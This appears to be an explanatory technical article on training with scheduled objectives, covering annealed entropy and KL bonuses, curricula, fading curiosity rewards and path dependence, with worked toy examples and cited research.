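# Training with a scheduled objective: annealed bonuses, curricula and fading curiosity rewards

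## What is a scheduled objective?

A scheduled objective is a training objective whose terms, weights or data change by design during a single training run. To train a neural network, a program measures how well the network does on a batch of examples, adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve that measure slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers often change the measure during a run. For example, they reward randomness early and withdraw the reward later, put easy tasks before hard ones, or give a bonus for unfamiliar situations that shrinks as the situations become familiar. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, describe modern reinforcement learning systems as "rarely trained on a single, static task".

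A moving measure makes it hard to say what the run is optimising. Stating that question exactly takes a little vocabulary.

### Policies, rewards and gradient steps

Most of these schedules are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward typically arrives once, at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

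The objective is the quantity that training raises, in the plainest case the reward that the policy earns on average. A loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, so that lowering the loss and raising the objective are one operation. With θ for the parameters, a gradient step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda_t \, \nabla J(\theta_t)$$

Here ∇J, the gradient, is the direction in which the objective J rises fastest from the current parameters, and λ, the learning rate, sets how far to move. The program must estimate the gradient from samples. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to one question, say sixteen. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's mean more probable and the others less probable. If all sixteen get the same score, the question's reward contributes nothing to the step.

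### The general formula

At step t, a run with a scheduled objective takes its gradient step on

$$J_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_t,\,\pi_\theta}[\,r\,] \;+\; \alpha_t\, H(\pi_\theta) \;-\; \beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \eta_t\, \mathbb{E}_{D_t,\,\pi_\theta}[\,b_t\,]$$

The first term is the expected task reward r of the policy π on tasks drawn from the distribution D at step t. A curriculum is a planned order or changing mixture of tasks, which the formula represents as a D that changes with t.

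The second term is the entropy bonus. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the available actions, is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action and highest when every action is equally likely. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives when it might otherwise settle on the first thing that earns reward. Yang and colleagues note that too small a weight α fails to prevent a collapse into near-certainty, while too large a weight makes the policy needlessly random. They add that language-model researchers have had strong results both with and without the bonus.

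The third term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, often a frozen copy of the network from the start of the run. For a language model, this discourages the policy from sacrificing fluent, sensible text for a higher score.

The last term, b, is an intrinsic reward, for example for novelty, that the training system computes itself and adds to the task reward. It is useful because task rewards can be so rare that a policy acting at random almost never receives one.

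Theorists call the weights α and β temperatures. A higher temperature makes the policy more random or, with a KL penalty, keeps it closer to the reference. Annealing means gradually moving such a weight towards its end value, often zero.

Annealing a coefficient changes which policy is best, even when the task and its reward stay the same. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the objective is reward plus α times entropy. The best policy picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 88% at α = 0.5, and approaches 100% as α approaches zero. A KL penalty with coefficient β has a similar effect, but it pulls the policy toward a reference policy instead of toward equal probabilities. If the reference policy picks the better action 1% of the time, the best policy picks it 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the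 time at β = 0.1.

Some schedules change the loss of the critic, a second network that many reinforcement learning systems train to predict future reward. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) use such a schedule in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Early in the run, their critic learns to predict something close to the best reward obtainable from a situation, which speeds learning but produces overestimates. By the end, it predicts the average reward under the current policy. A single parameter controls this change and falls linearly from near 1 to 0.5.

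### What drives a schedule

In Omura and colleagues' schedule, the coefficient depends only on the step number, so an engineer can write out the whole schedule before the run begins. RLlib, a reinforcement learning software library, has built-in support for this kind of schedule. According to Ray's *rllib algorithms*, a user may give the entropy coefficient as a list of step numbers and values, and the library interpolates linearly between them.

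In other schedules, a controller measures some property of the policy and adjusts the coefficient in response. Intel Labs' *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the usual method for a KL penalty. After each round of training, the controller compares the measured divergence with a target, raises the penalty if the divergence was too high, lowers it if it was too low, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar controller, with the policy's entropy in the first iteration as the reference value and a coefficient that can push entropy up or down. Some controllers of this kind are methods for solving a constrained problem that stays fixed throughout training.

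A curriculum can also depend on feedback. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler for training language models to use a computer's command line. The scheduler arranges practice environments in successive generations and opens the next generation only once the policy passes the current one often enough. This threshold keeps the policy on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, which are the only tasks GRPO can learn from.

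The remaining schedules depend on the policy's experience. The standard example is the count-based bonus, an intrinsic reward that falls with the number of times the policy has visited a state. The weight η can stay constant for the whole run because the bonus b itself shrinks. No single curve against time describes this schedule, because b shrinks at different rates for different states. A robot gets almost no bonus for a corridor it has crossed a thousand times, but still gets the full bonus for the unexplored room beside it. Language models seldom produce the same long text twice, so exact counts are useless for them. Yang and colleagues describe a method called MERCI that estimates a substitute, the pseudo-count, over whole lines of reasoning.

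Practical systems combine changes driven by feedback with changes driven by a clock. In mujocolab's robot-training library, walking robots move up to harder terrain when they cover enough ground and back down when they fall short. The range of speeds they must match and the weights on individual reward terms change at fixed step counts. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used feedback to hold a language model's entropy at the level of its first batch for the first 60% of the run, then lowered the target to 90% of that level on a fixed schedule.

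The controller of Liao and colleagues is also a borderline case, since it adds no term to the loss. It adjusts the sampling temperature (distinct from the temperatures α and β), which sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens, and so changes the answers that the run learns from. They avoided an entropy bonus because a constant coefficient does not guarantee a constant influence. As the model improves, more groups of answers are uniformly correct, and the reward stops contributing to those steps, leaving only the bonus to affect the update. In their experiments, training with the bonus did worse than training without it.

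### Learning rates and losses in language-model training

Nearly every large training run also has a learning-rate schedule, but that schedule does not change how the objective ranks policies. In the gradient step above, the learning rate λ only scales the update. Halving it has the same effect as halving the whole objective, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the two-action example, the best policy at α = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time for any λ. A learning-rate schedule can still affect where a run ends up, because it changes how far and how noisily the parameters move.

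*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a case in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek changed the learning rate and the objective at the same moment in pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The smaller of its two models trained on 32 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. When the fall began, the engineers also cut the weight on a secondary loss, multi-token prediction, from 0.3 to 0.1. This loss penalizes errors in predicting a token beyond the next one. The lower learning rate made the steps smaller, while the lower weight changed how much multi-token errors counted relative to next-token errors. For example, if an update raises next-token loss by 0.2 and lowers multi-token loss by 1, it lowers the total loss by 0.1 under the old weight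 but raises it by 0.1 under the new one.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model from another laboratory, describes the same cut, from 0.3 to 0.1, after 15 trillion tokens. Both runs also lengthened their training texts, which is a curriculum in the sense of a moving D. DeepSeek's went from 4,000 tokens to a million in stages. Schedules within a run need not change at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later model's learning rate held steady for 28 trillion tokens, fell until 40 trillion, and then held again until training ended at 45 trillion. The jump to million-token texts came at 34 trillion, in the middle of the fall.

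Schedules are equally common in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries. The KL weight in their loss has a time index and drops from 0.005 to 0.001 to 0. They used the KL penalty to keep the policy varied enough to explore early in training, then removed it.

A training objective can change during a run without any change in its listed coefficients. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, gives a KL weight of 0.001 throughout the first reinforcement learning stage. But every 400 steps, the engineers replaced the reference policy with the current one, which reset the measured distance to zero and changed which policy the penalty kept the model close to. In the second stage, of 1,700 steps, they included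 general instructions and rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400, because they had found that longer training on the preference reward risked reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### What the run might be said to pursue

Suppose that α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the run in the two-action example. One could describe the run's objective in at least five ways.

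- The run pursues its last loss, and the earlier ones are a means of getting there. The target is a policy that always picks the better action.
- It pursues each loss in turn. The target starts at 73% and climbs to 100%, and no one objective covers the whole run.
- It pursues the average of its losses. The average weight on entropy is 0.5, so the target is a policy that picks the better action 88% of the time.
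- It pursues one fixed problem of a higher order, such as finding the most rewarding policy within a set number of steps. The moving weight then belongs to the method of solution and not to the goal.
- It pursues nothing. Each step raises some quantity, but the run as a whole is a chain of updates, and calling it the pursuit of an objective adds nothing to a description of the chain.

The first three answers lead to different policies even in a problem this small. The fourth can lead to the same policy as any of them, depending on which problem one writes down, and under the fifth there is no target.

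Path dependence also bears on the choice. It means that the result depends on the route through the earlier losses as well as on the last loss. Adamczyk and colleagues explain it with an analogy from physics. Changing the temperature of a physical system infinitely slowly takes an amount of work that depends only on the start and the end, while changing it at any finite speed takes extra work that depends on the path. They treat a reinforcement learning schedule in the same way, and the infinitely slow case corresponds to a policy that has fully adapted at every stage.

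### The run and the trained agent

All five answers concern the training run, the process of sampling, scoring and updating. When the run ends, it leaves a policy with fixed parameters, which turns situations into action probabilities without using a loss. The trained agent's goal is whatever this policy steers towards, and the evidence for it is how the agent behaves in new situations. That goal need not match any loss used in the run.

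Suppose a robot learns to leave mazes while a novelty bonus fades from large to zero, so that by the end of training it is rewarded only for getting out. In a maze with a locked exit, it might wait at the door or explore corridors it has not yet seen. Either disposition could have earned a perfect score in the training mazes, where the exit always opened.

Researchers commonly use "agent" for both the learning procedure and the trained system that is deployed, which blurs the distinction between their objectives. In a standard formulation, Yang and colleagues write that "the ultimate goal of the RL agent is to learn a policy" that maximises reward, where "agent" means the learning procedure. Training could optimise exactly for its last loss and still produce a system that steers towards something else. It could also produce a system that steers steadily towards one thing, even if the training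 run had no objective of its own.

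## When does the last loss alone decide the result?

Two training runs can reach the same final loss function through different schedules. Whether they end with the same parameters depends mainly on how many minima that function has, but also on the speed of the schedule and the noise in training.

### One minimum

Consider a loss with a single parameter x, whose minimum moves at a steady speed c:

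$$L_t(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - ct)^2$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small and x moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Here that means dx/dt = ct − x. The gap g = ct − x between the minimum and the parameter then follows dg/dt = c − g, which has the solution

$$g(t) = c + (g(0) - c)\,e^{-t}$$

The effect of the starting point decays exponentially, and x settles at a distance c behind the minimum, where the slope is just steep enough to move x as fast as the minimum moves. When the schedule stops, the lag also decays, falling below 1% of c after five units of time. A run that holds its last loss for a while therefore ends at the last minimum, whatever the earlier losses were. A run that changes its loss very slowly also ends there, because c is close to zero.

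The same is true with many parameters if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount and so has exactly one minimum. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) bounds the tracking error of gradient descent when such a loss moves. The bound has two parts, the effect of the starting point, which shrinks geometrically, and an error due to the drift of the minimum. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) shows that noise adds a third part when the program estimates gradients from samples. In *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020) prove a lower limit on the lag for a general class of methods that use only gradients.

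Neural-network losses are not strongly convex. They have many minima, and some of these are flat regions where every point has the same loss, as when two policies earn the same reward.

### Two minima

A loss with two valleys is enough to break the rule:

$$f_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - kx$$

The schedule changes k, which tilts the loss landscape. If k rises slowly from −1 to 0.1, the run ends at x = −0.946, where the loss is −0.153. If k falls slowly from +1 to 0.1, the run ends at x = 1.047, where the loss is −0.352. Both runs finish on the same loss function, and its slope is zero at both points, so more gradient descent on that loss would change neither result. The schedule alone causes the difference, because at k = −1 and at k = +1 the loss has only one valley, and every starting value of x leads into it.

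The left valley survives until k reaches 2/(3√3), about 0.385. The slope of the loss is zero where x³ − x = k, and the curve x³ − x has a peak of that height at x = −1/√3, about −0.577. As long as k is below the peak, the equation has a solution to the left of it, which is a minimum because the curvature of the loss, 3x² − 1, is positive there. As k rises, this minimum moves towards the peak and its curvature falls. When k reaches the height of the peak, the curvature reaches zero, the minimum meets the maximum that separates the two valleys, and both vanish. This is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The left valley stopped being the deeper one at k = 0, but gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current point, so a run in the left valley stays there until the valley disappears.

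An engineer could erase this history by raising k to 0.4 before returning it to 0.1. The left valley does not exist at 0.4, so the run slides to the right, but slowly, because the slope is almost zero near where the minimum was. The crossing takes more than ten units of time, whereas settling into an ordinary valley takes about one. If k returns to 0.1 too soon, the run falls back into the left valley.

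*Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima* (Ding, Lavaei and Arcak, 2019) proves a general version of the survival argument. If the curvature at a moving minimum stays above a fixed positive value, the minimum follows a smooth path and cannot split or merge with another. A run that tracks the minimum closely enough stays with it, even if that minimum is a poor one.

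They also show that a faster schedule can lead to a better result. In their example, a landscape with a shallow valley at −2 and a deeper one at 1 slides from side to side, and the run starts in the shallow valley. With a swing of 5, a responsive run stays there. A run three times as sluggish lags far enough behind to end up in the deeper valley, and one eight times as sluggish follows neither. Doubling the swing also gets the responsive run out of the shallow valley. Lag only adds error when there is a single minimum, but here it can move a run out of the shallow valley.

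### Trapping in neural networks

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced this kind of trapping in three-layer networks with 170 parameters. The data contained two features, one slightly weaker than the other. The loss was the prediction error plus an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In a three-layer network, the penalty for representing a feature grows as the two-thirds power of the feature's strength. This penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so a network that has lost a feature is in a local minimum and does not regain the feature by gradient descent alone.

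Ersoy and Wiesner found that with a penalty weight of 0.32, networks with fresh random parameters learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They also continued training at 0.32 with networks first trained at 0.361, just above the weight at which the weaker feature disappears. These networks lacked the weaker feature for about 5,500 epochs and then acquired it abruptly. Networks first trained at 0.43, where both features disappear, needed more than 10,000 epochs. After 5,000 epochs at 0.32, the networks first trained at higher weights therefore still differed from those that started fresh, although all were being trained on the same loss.

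The networks escaped because each training step used a small random batch of data, and the resulting noise eventually carried them over the barrier. The escape time grew roughly exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. The last loss therefore decides the result if training lasts long enough, but larger batches or a lower learning rate reduce the noise and keep the networks trapped longer.

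The barriers could be calculated because these networks were linear, but linearity also limits what the networks can represent. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner, 2025) reports similar transitions in networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports path dependence in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

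An earlier loss can also affect which function a network computes. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) describes experiments that compared networks by their outputs on 10,000 test examples. Some networks started from random parameters, while others first trained each layer on a separate loss that used no labels. All then trained on the same labelled task, yet the two groups ended in regions of function space that did not overlap. Each run within a group ended in a different minimum, so the schedule determined the region but the exact endpoint within it depended on chance.

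Earlier loss settings don't always affect the final result. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) tested whether they do in networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Halfway through training, the researchers changed the weight on a regularisation term from 100 times too low or too high to a nearly optimal value. The networks quickly joined the same path as those trained with the better value from the start. An earlier weight has a lasting effect only if it puts the network somewhere that training on the final loss cannot move it from.

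### Choosing the route deliberately

If the route can determine the valley, an engineer can try to choose a good route. Continuation methods, also called homotopy methods, begin with an easy loss M and gradually turn it into the loss of interest L:

$$L_s(\theta) = (1 - s)\,M(\theta) + s\,L(\theta), \qquad s \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

The program solves the problem at s = 0, increases s slightly, and starts the next problem from the previous solution. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (Pathak and Paffenroth, 2025) justifies this with the implicit function theorem. As long as the matrix of second derivatives at the solution is invertible, a small change in s moves the solution smoothly to a unique nearby point. At a fold the matrix is not invertible, and the method can no longer follow the solution as s increases.

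Their remedy measures progress by distance along the curve of solutions and lets s go backwards where necessary. In the double well, with k in place of s, such a method would follow the left valley up to k = 0.385, return along the maximum between the valleys to k = −0.385, and go forwards along the right valley. On MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, a small classifier trained this way reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary training. With a different easy loss, it reached only 77.2%. These results come from very small problems, but they show that the choice of M matters.

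Graduated optimisation obtains the easy loss by smoothing the hard one. The smoothed loss at a point is the average of the original loss over a ball of radius δ around it:

$$\hat f_\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[\,f(x + \delta u)\,]$$

where u is a random point in the unit ball. The program can estimate the gradient by shifting the parameters at random and taking the ordinary gradient there. Training starts with a large δ, which blurs out small valleys, and then reduces it.

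In the double-well example, smoothing replaces the term −x²/2 with −(1 − δ²)x²/2 and adds a constant. At k = 0.1 and δ = 1, the only minimum is at x = 0.464. As δ shrinks to zero, this minimum moves continuously to 1.047, the better of the two final points. The worse valley reappears only when δ falls below about 0.77, and by then the run is at about 0.74, on the other side of the barrier. But smoothing favours wide valleys, so in other problems a wide, shallow valley can draw the run away from a deep, narrow one.

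*On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives conditions under which graduated optimization finds the global minimum. Each time the amount of smoothing, δ, halves, the minimum of the smoothed loss must move by no more than half the old δ. The smoothed loss must also be strongly convex within 3δ of its minimum, with curvature of at least σ. The solution at each level of smoothing is then a safe starting point for the next. Under these conditions, the algorithm comes within ε of the lowest possible loss, with high probability, in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/(σ²ε²).

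Those conditions are hard to check for a large network. Hazan and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units on reduced MNIST images. Ordinary training often stalled in a narrow valley, which disappeared from the loss surface at δ = 7. A large fixed δ gave fast progress but a higher final error than a small one. Starting at δ = 7 and then reducing it gave a much better result than ordinary training.

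Many other guarantees are weaker. According to *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026), the proofs for single-loop Gaussian homotopy methods, which smooth the objective with a bell-shaped average, establish only that the run reaches a point of zero slope. Both endpoints of the double-well example are such points. The paper credits the first global guarantee with Gaussian smoothing to a 2025 method by Xu, which transforms the objective beforehand and needs no smoothing schedule. The bound on that method's running time grows as the fourth power of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 10²⁴ for a network with a million parameters.

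Hazan and colleagues judge a run only by the original, unsmoothed loss, so the standard of success stays fixed even though the training loss changes.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing looks for the lowest point of a fixed energy U by moving downhill with random kicks, whose size depends on a temperature T that falls towards zero. Bengio treats it and continuation as one general strategy, in which a sequence of easier problems leads to the real one, but annealing never changes the function it searches. At a constant temperature, the search settles into a distribution p, with p(x) proportional to e^(−U(x)/T). In the double well at k = 0.1, a search at T = 0.05 spends about 98% of its time in the better valley.

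This distribution is also the one that minimises the free energy

$$F_T(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[\,U\,] - T\,H(p)$$

where H is the entropy of p. Cooling leaves U alone but changes F at every step. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proves a broader version of this result that covers noisy gradient descent on certain very wide two-layer networks. At a fixed temperature the process converges to the minimum of the free energy. If the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log t, the loss converges to the minimum of the plain loss, with no entropy term.

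The logarithm comes from the time needed to escape a valley. To leave the worse valley at k = 0.1, the search must climb 0.158, which takes a time of order e^(0.158/T). Under the schedule T = E/log t, this equals t^(0.158/E). If E is greater than 0.158, the escape time grows more slowly than the time already elapsed, so the search keeps escaping. If E is smaller, the search can get stuck in the worse valley. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) proves that a version of the search with momentum converges under slow logarithmic cooling and fails under faster cooling.

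Safe cooling is very slow. With E = 0.16, the double-well search needs about nine million units of time to reach T = 0.01 and about 80 trillion to reach T = 0.005. *On the Generalised Langevin Equation for Simulated Annealing* (2020) describes a trade-off in choosing E, since a small E makes the search lag behind the distribution for the current temperature, while a large E makes that distribution approach the minimum slowly. If cooling is faster than the theory allows, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can depend on the schedule.

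The mathematics leaves it unclear whether the temperature is part of the objective or part of the search method. At a fixed temperature, noisy descent on U and descent on the free energy are two descriptions of the same process. Chizat notes that once the temperature changes, the process is no longer strictly a gradient flow.

Whether the temperature is part of the goal or only a search tool depends on how people judge the answer. Someone who uses simulated annealing to plan delivery routes judges the final plan by its length and would skip the cooling if a colleague supplied the shortest plan, so the temperature only serves the search. An engineer might instead keep an entropy bonus at the end of training because varied behaviour helps a robot cope with surprises. That engineer would not exchange the robot's policy for a deterministic one with a slightly higher reward, which makes the temperature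 part of the goal. A bonus that falls to zero is normally a search tool, but the updates alone are not enough to tell what the engineer wanted.

### The cost of changing the objective quickly

Adamczyk and colleagues use a different part of thermodynamics to ask how a schedule should move between two given objectives. They try to minimise excess work, the extra work done because the objective changes at a finite speed. In the simplest example, the single moving minimum, the minimum moves at speed c with a lag of c, so excess work accumulates at a rate of c². Moving a distance D takes time D/c, so the total excess work is cD, and halving the speed halves it.

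With several adjustable settings u, such as the weights on different rewards, the corresponding formula is

$$W_{\text{ex}} \approx \int \dot u^{\top}\, \zeta(u)\, \dot u \; dt$$

Here u̇ is how fast the settings change, and ζ is the friction tensor, a matrix that measures resistance to change. Sivak and Crooks derived the formula for physical systems in *Thermodynamic metrics and optimal paths* (2012). In reinforcement learning, the entries of ζ depend on how strongly the reward responds to each setting as the policy acts. Friction is high where this response fluctuates a lot and the fluctuations last for many steps.

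The formula defines a distance between settings, and the schedule that minimizes the formula's value follows a geodesic, the shortest path by that distance. Moving in a straight line at constant speed is optimal only if the friction is the same everywhere (a flat geometry). Suppose one setting has to move from 0 to 1 in one unit of time, with friction 1 over the first half of the distance and 9 over the second. Constant speed gives a value of 5. The best schedule spends a quarter of the time on the first half and three quarters on the second, which reduces the value to 4.

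Adamczyk and colleagues tested the idea on a 7 × 7 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. When the corners are equally attractive, tiny changes in the weights can switch which corner the policy heads for, and the friction becomes very large. The geodesic avoids most of the weights where this happens, and the policy lost less reward along it than along the straight line.

For an entropy bonus, the theory gives a schedule called minimum excess work (MEW). It lowers the temperature α at a rate proportional to α² divided by the square root of the friction, which the program estimates from recent rewards. The temperature therefore falls more slowly when rewards fluctuate strongly. On Humanoid-v5, a simulated human body that learns to walk, MEW outperformed two constant temperatures and the standard automatic controller. The controller cut the temperature quickly, which made the policy almost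 deterministic, and later raised it again. MEW lowered it steadily and varied less between runs.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from one environment with five runs for each method. The experiment did not compare MEW with a simple linear decay, so it does not show that MEW's friction estimate is better than an ordinary gradual schedule. The estimate is also approximate because it uses the last 5,000 stored steps, during which the policy was changing.

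*Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) explains that the friction formula becomes exact only for very long schedules. Adamczyk and colleagues also assume that the policy stays close to the optimum for the current objective throughout, which excludes the trapping in the double-well example. If applied along the left valley, the formula would give a value near zero for a slow run from k = −1 to k = 0.1, although the run ends with a loss 0.2 above the lowest available.

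## Does an entropy bonus leave a trace once it is gone?

When an entropy bonus fades to zero, training finishes on the task reward alone. If the task has a single best policy, a slow enough fade leads to that policy, and the bonus affects only how long training takes. If several policies tie for best, the bonus can still determine which one training reaches.

### The best policy at a fixed temperature

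Let q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the reward that follows from it now and later. At temperature α, the best policy π maximises the average value plus α times the entropy. A little algebra turns this sum into

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) + \alpha H(\pi) \;=\; \alpha \log Z \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\alpha(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a e^{q(a)/\alpha}$$

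The term α log Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_α. Therefore π_α, known as the softmax policy, is the only optimal policy. In a task with several steps, q also includes the entropy bonuses the policy will collect later.

Only the differences in value relative to the temperature matter. For two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, the softmax policy sharpens as follows:

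| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.0269 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.00067 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.0000045 |

A fixed bonus therefore biases the result, because the policy keeps taking the worse action some of the time. But the bias becomes tiny once the temperature α is well below the difference in value. A standard bound, proportional to α, allows a loss of 0.0069 at α = 0.01, about 1,500 times the true loss. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α in every problem with finitely many states and actions, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound.

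### Removing the bias

Engineers accept some bias because the bonus can speed up training. The plain gradient pushes on each action in proportion to its current probability, so it does little to restore the best action once that action has become very unlikely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Exact gradient ascent came close to the best policy within 100 steps when the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

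Mei and colleagues prove that without a bonus, the lost reward shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. With a fixed bonus, the policy approaches the softmax policy exponentially fast, but that is the wrong policy. They consider two remedies for bandits, which are problems with a single decision. One is to train with the bonus for a while and then switch it off. The right moment depends on Δ, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, which an engineer rarely knows. The other is to lower the temperature gradually:

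$$\alpha_t = \frac{c\,\Delta}{\log t}$$

The softmax policy's odds of taking the second-best action are then e^(−Δ/α_t), which equals t^(−1/c). The bias therefore falls as a power of t. With Δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the temperature reaches 0.01 after about 22,000 steps.

The policy must also keep up with this moving target. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, each step closes a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the smallest action probability, which goes to zero as the policy becomes certain. With two actions, this probability falls roughly as t^(−1/c). If c is below 1, the fractions have a finite sum, so the bound no longer shows that the policy catches up. Simulations suggest that the bound is too pessimistic, since the policy converged faster than without a bonus. Mei and colleagues left the problem open for tasks with many states.

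In *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) halve the temperature in stages so that they don't need to know Δ. Their proof relies on an unproven assumption about how slowly the gradient weakens as the temperature falls. In their experiments on ten-action bandits, the staged decay beat plain gradient ascent when the initial policy strongly favoured the worst action. A fixed temperature of 0.1 also moved away from the worst action quickly, but never reached the best policy. When the initial policy was uniform, the staged decay did about as well as no bonus.

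The temperature can safely decay much faster with a different algorithm. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) study a method whose updates do not shrink as an action becomes less likely, in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*. They split the error into the policy's distance from the best policy at the current temperature and the bias that the entropy bonus gives that best policy, then choose a schedule that balances the two. With finitely many actions, a temperature of 1/(s + 1) at training time s gives an error of order 1/S after a run of length S. For general action sets, including continuous ones such as motor forces, they use 1/√(s + 1) and get an error of order 1/√S, up to a logarithmic factor.

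Sethi and colleagues also show that a constant temperature does at least as well as a decaying one, up to logarithmic factors, if the engineer knows S in advance and sets the temperature accordingly. In this theory, the benefit of decay is that the run can continue indefinitely and keep improving.

### How a vanished bonus breaks ties

Many tasks have more than one optimal policy. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, with finitely many states and actions, annealing selects the optimal policy with the smallest discounted KL divergence from the reference policy. This measure adds up the divergence at every state the policy visits, giving later visits less weight. An entropy bonus corresponds to a uniform reference policy, so annealing it selects the optimal policy with the most discounted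 entropy.

The best policy at temperature α scores at least as well on reward minus α times the divergence as any policy that is optimal for the plain reward. It cannot earn more reward than that policy, so its divergence must be no larger. This is true at every temperature, so it remains true in the limit, when the annealed policy is itself optimal for the plain reward.

A policy starts in state A, where one action leads to state B and the other to state C. In B, both actions earn 1. In C, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The episode then ends. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A policy that picks the rewarded action in C earns the same return through either state, so the reward alone does not favor either action at A.

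The bonus does not. Including the bonus, the best achievable value of a state is α log Z. This is 1 + α log 2 for B and 1 + α log(1 + e^(−1/α)) for C, which is almost exactly 1 at low temperatures. Seen from A, B is therefore worth about 0.9 × α log 2 more. That advantage vanishes as α falls, but the softmax formula divides it by α, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi(\text{B})}{\pi(\text{C})} \;\to\; e^{0.9 \log 2} = 2^{0.9} \approx 1.87$$

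The policy goes to B 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 65% of the time at 0.1, and it stays at 65% as the temperature falls to zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose temperature decoupling, which reaches a different optimal policy. The program learns the action values at a temperature σ but acts on them at a higher temperature α, and lowers both toward zero so that σ/α also goes to zero. B's advantage is now about 0.9 × σ log 2. Dividing it by α gives 0.9 × (σ/α) log 2, which goes to zero. With σ = α², the policy chooses B 51.6% of the time at α = 0.1 and 50.2% at α = 0.01. In general, the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each state. If the reference is uniform, every optimal action in a state becomes equally likely.

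Three routes earn the full reward, two through B and one through C. After ordinary annealing, the policy takes them 33%, 33% and 35% of the time, close to an even split over whole routes. After decoupled annealing, it takes them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, because it splits evenly at each decision.

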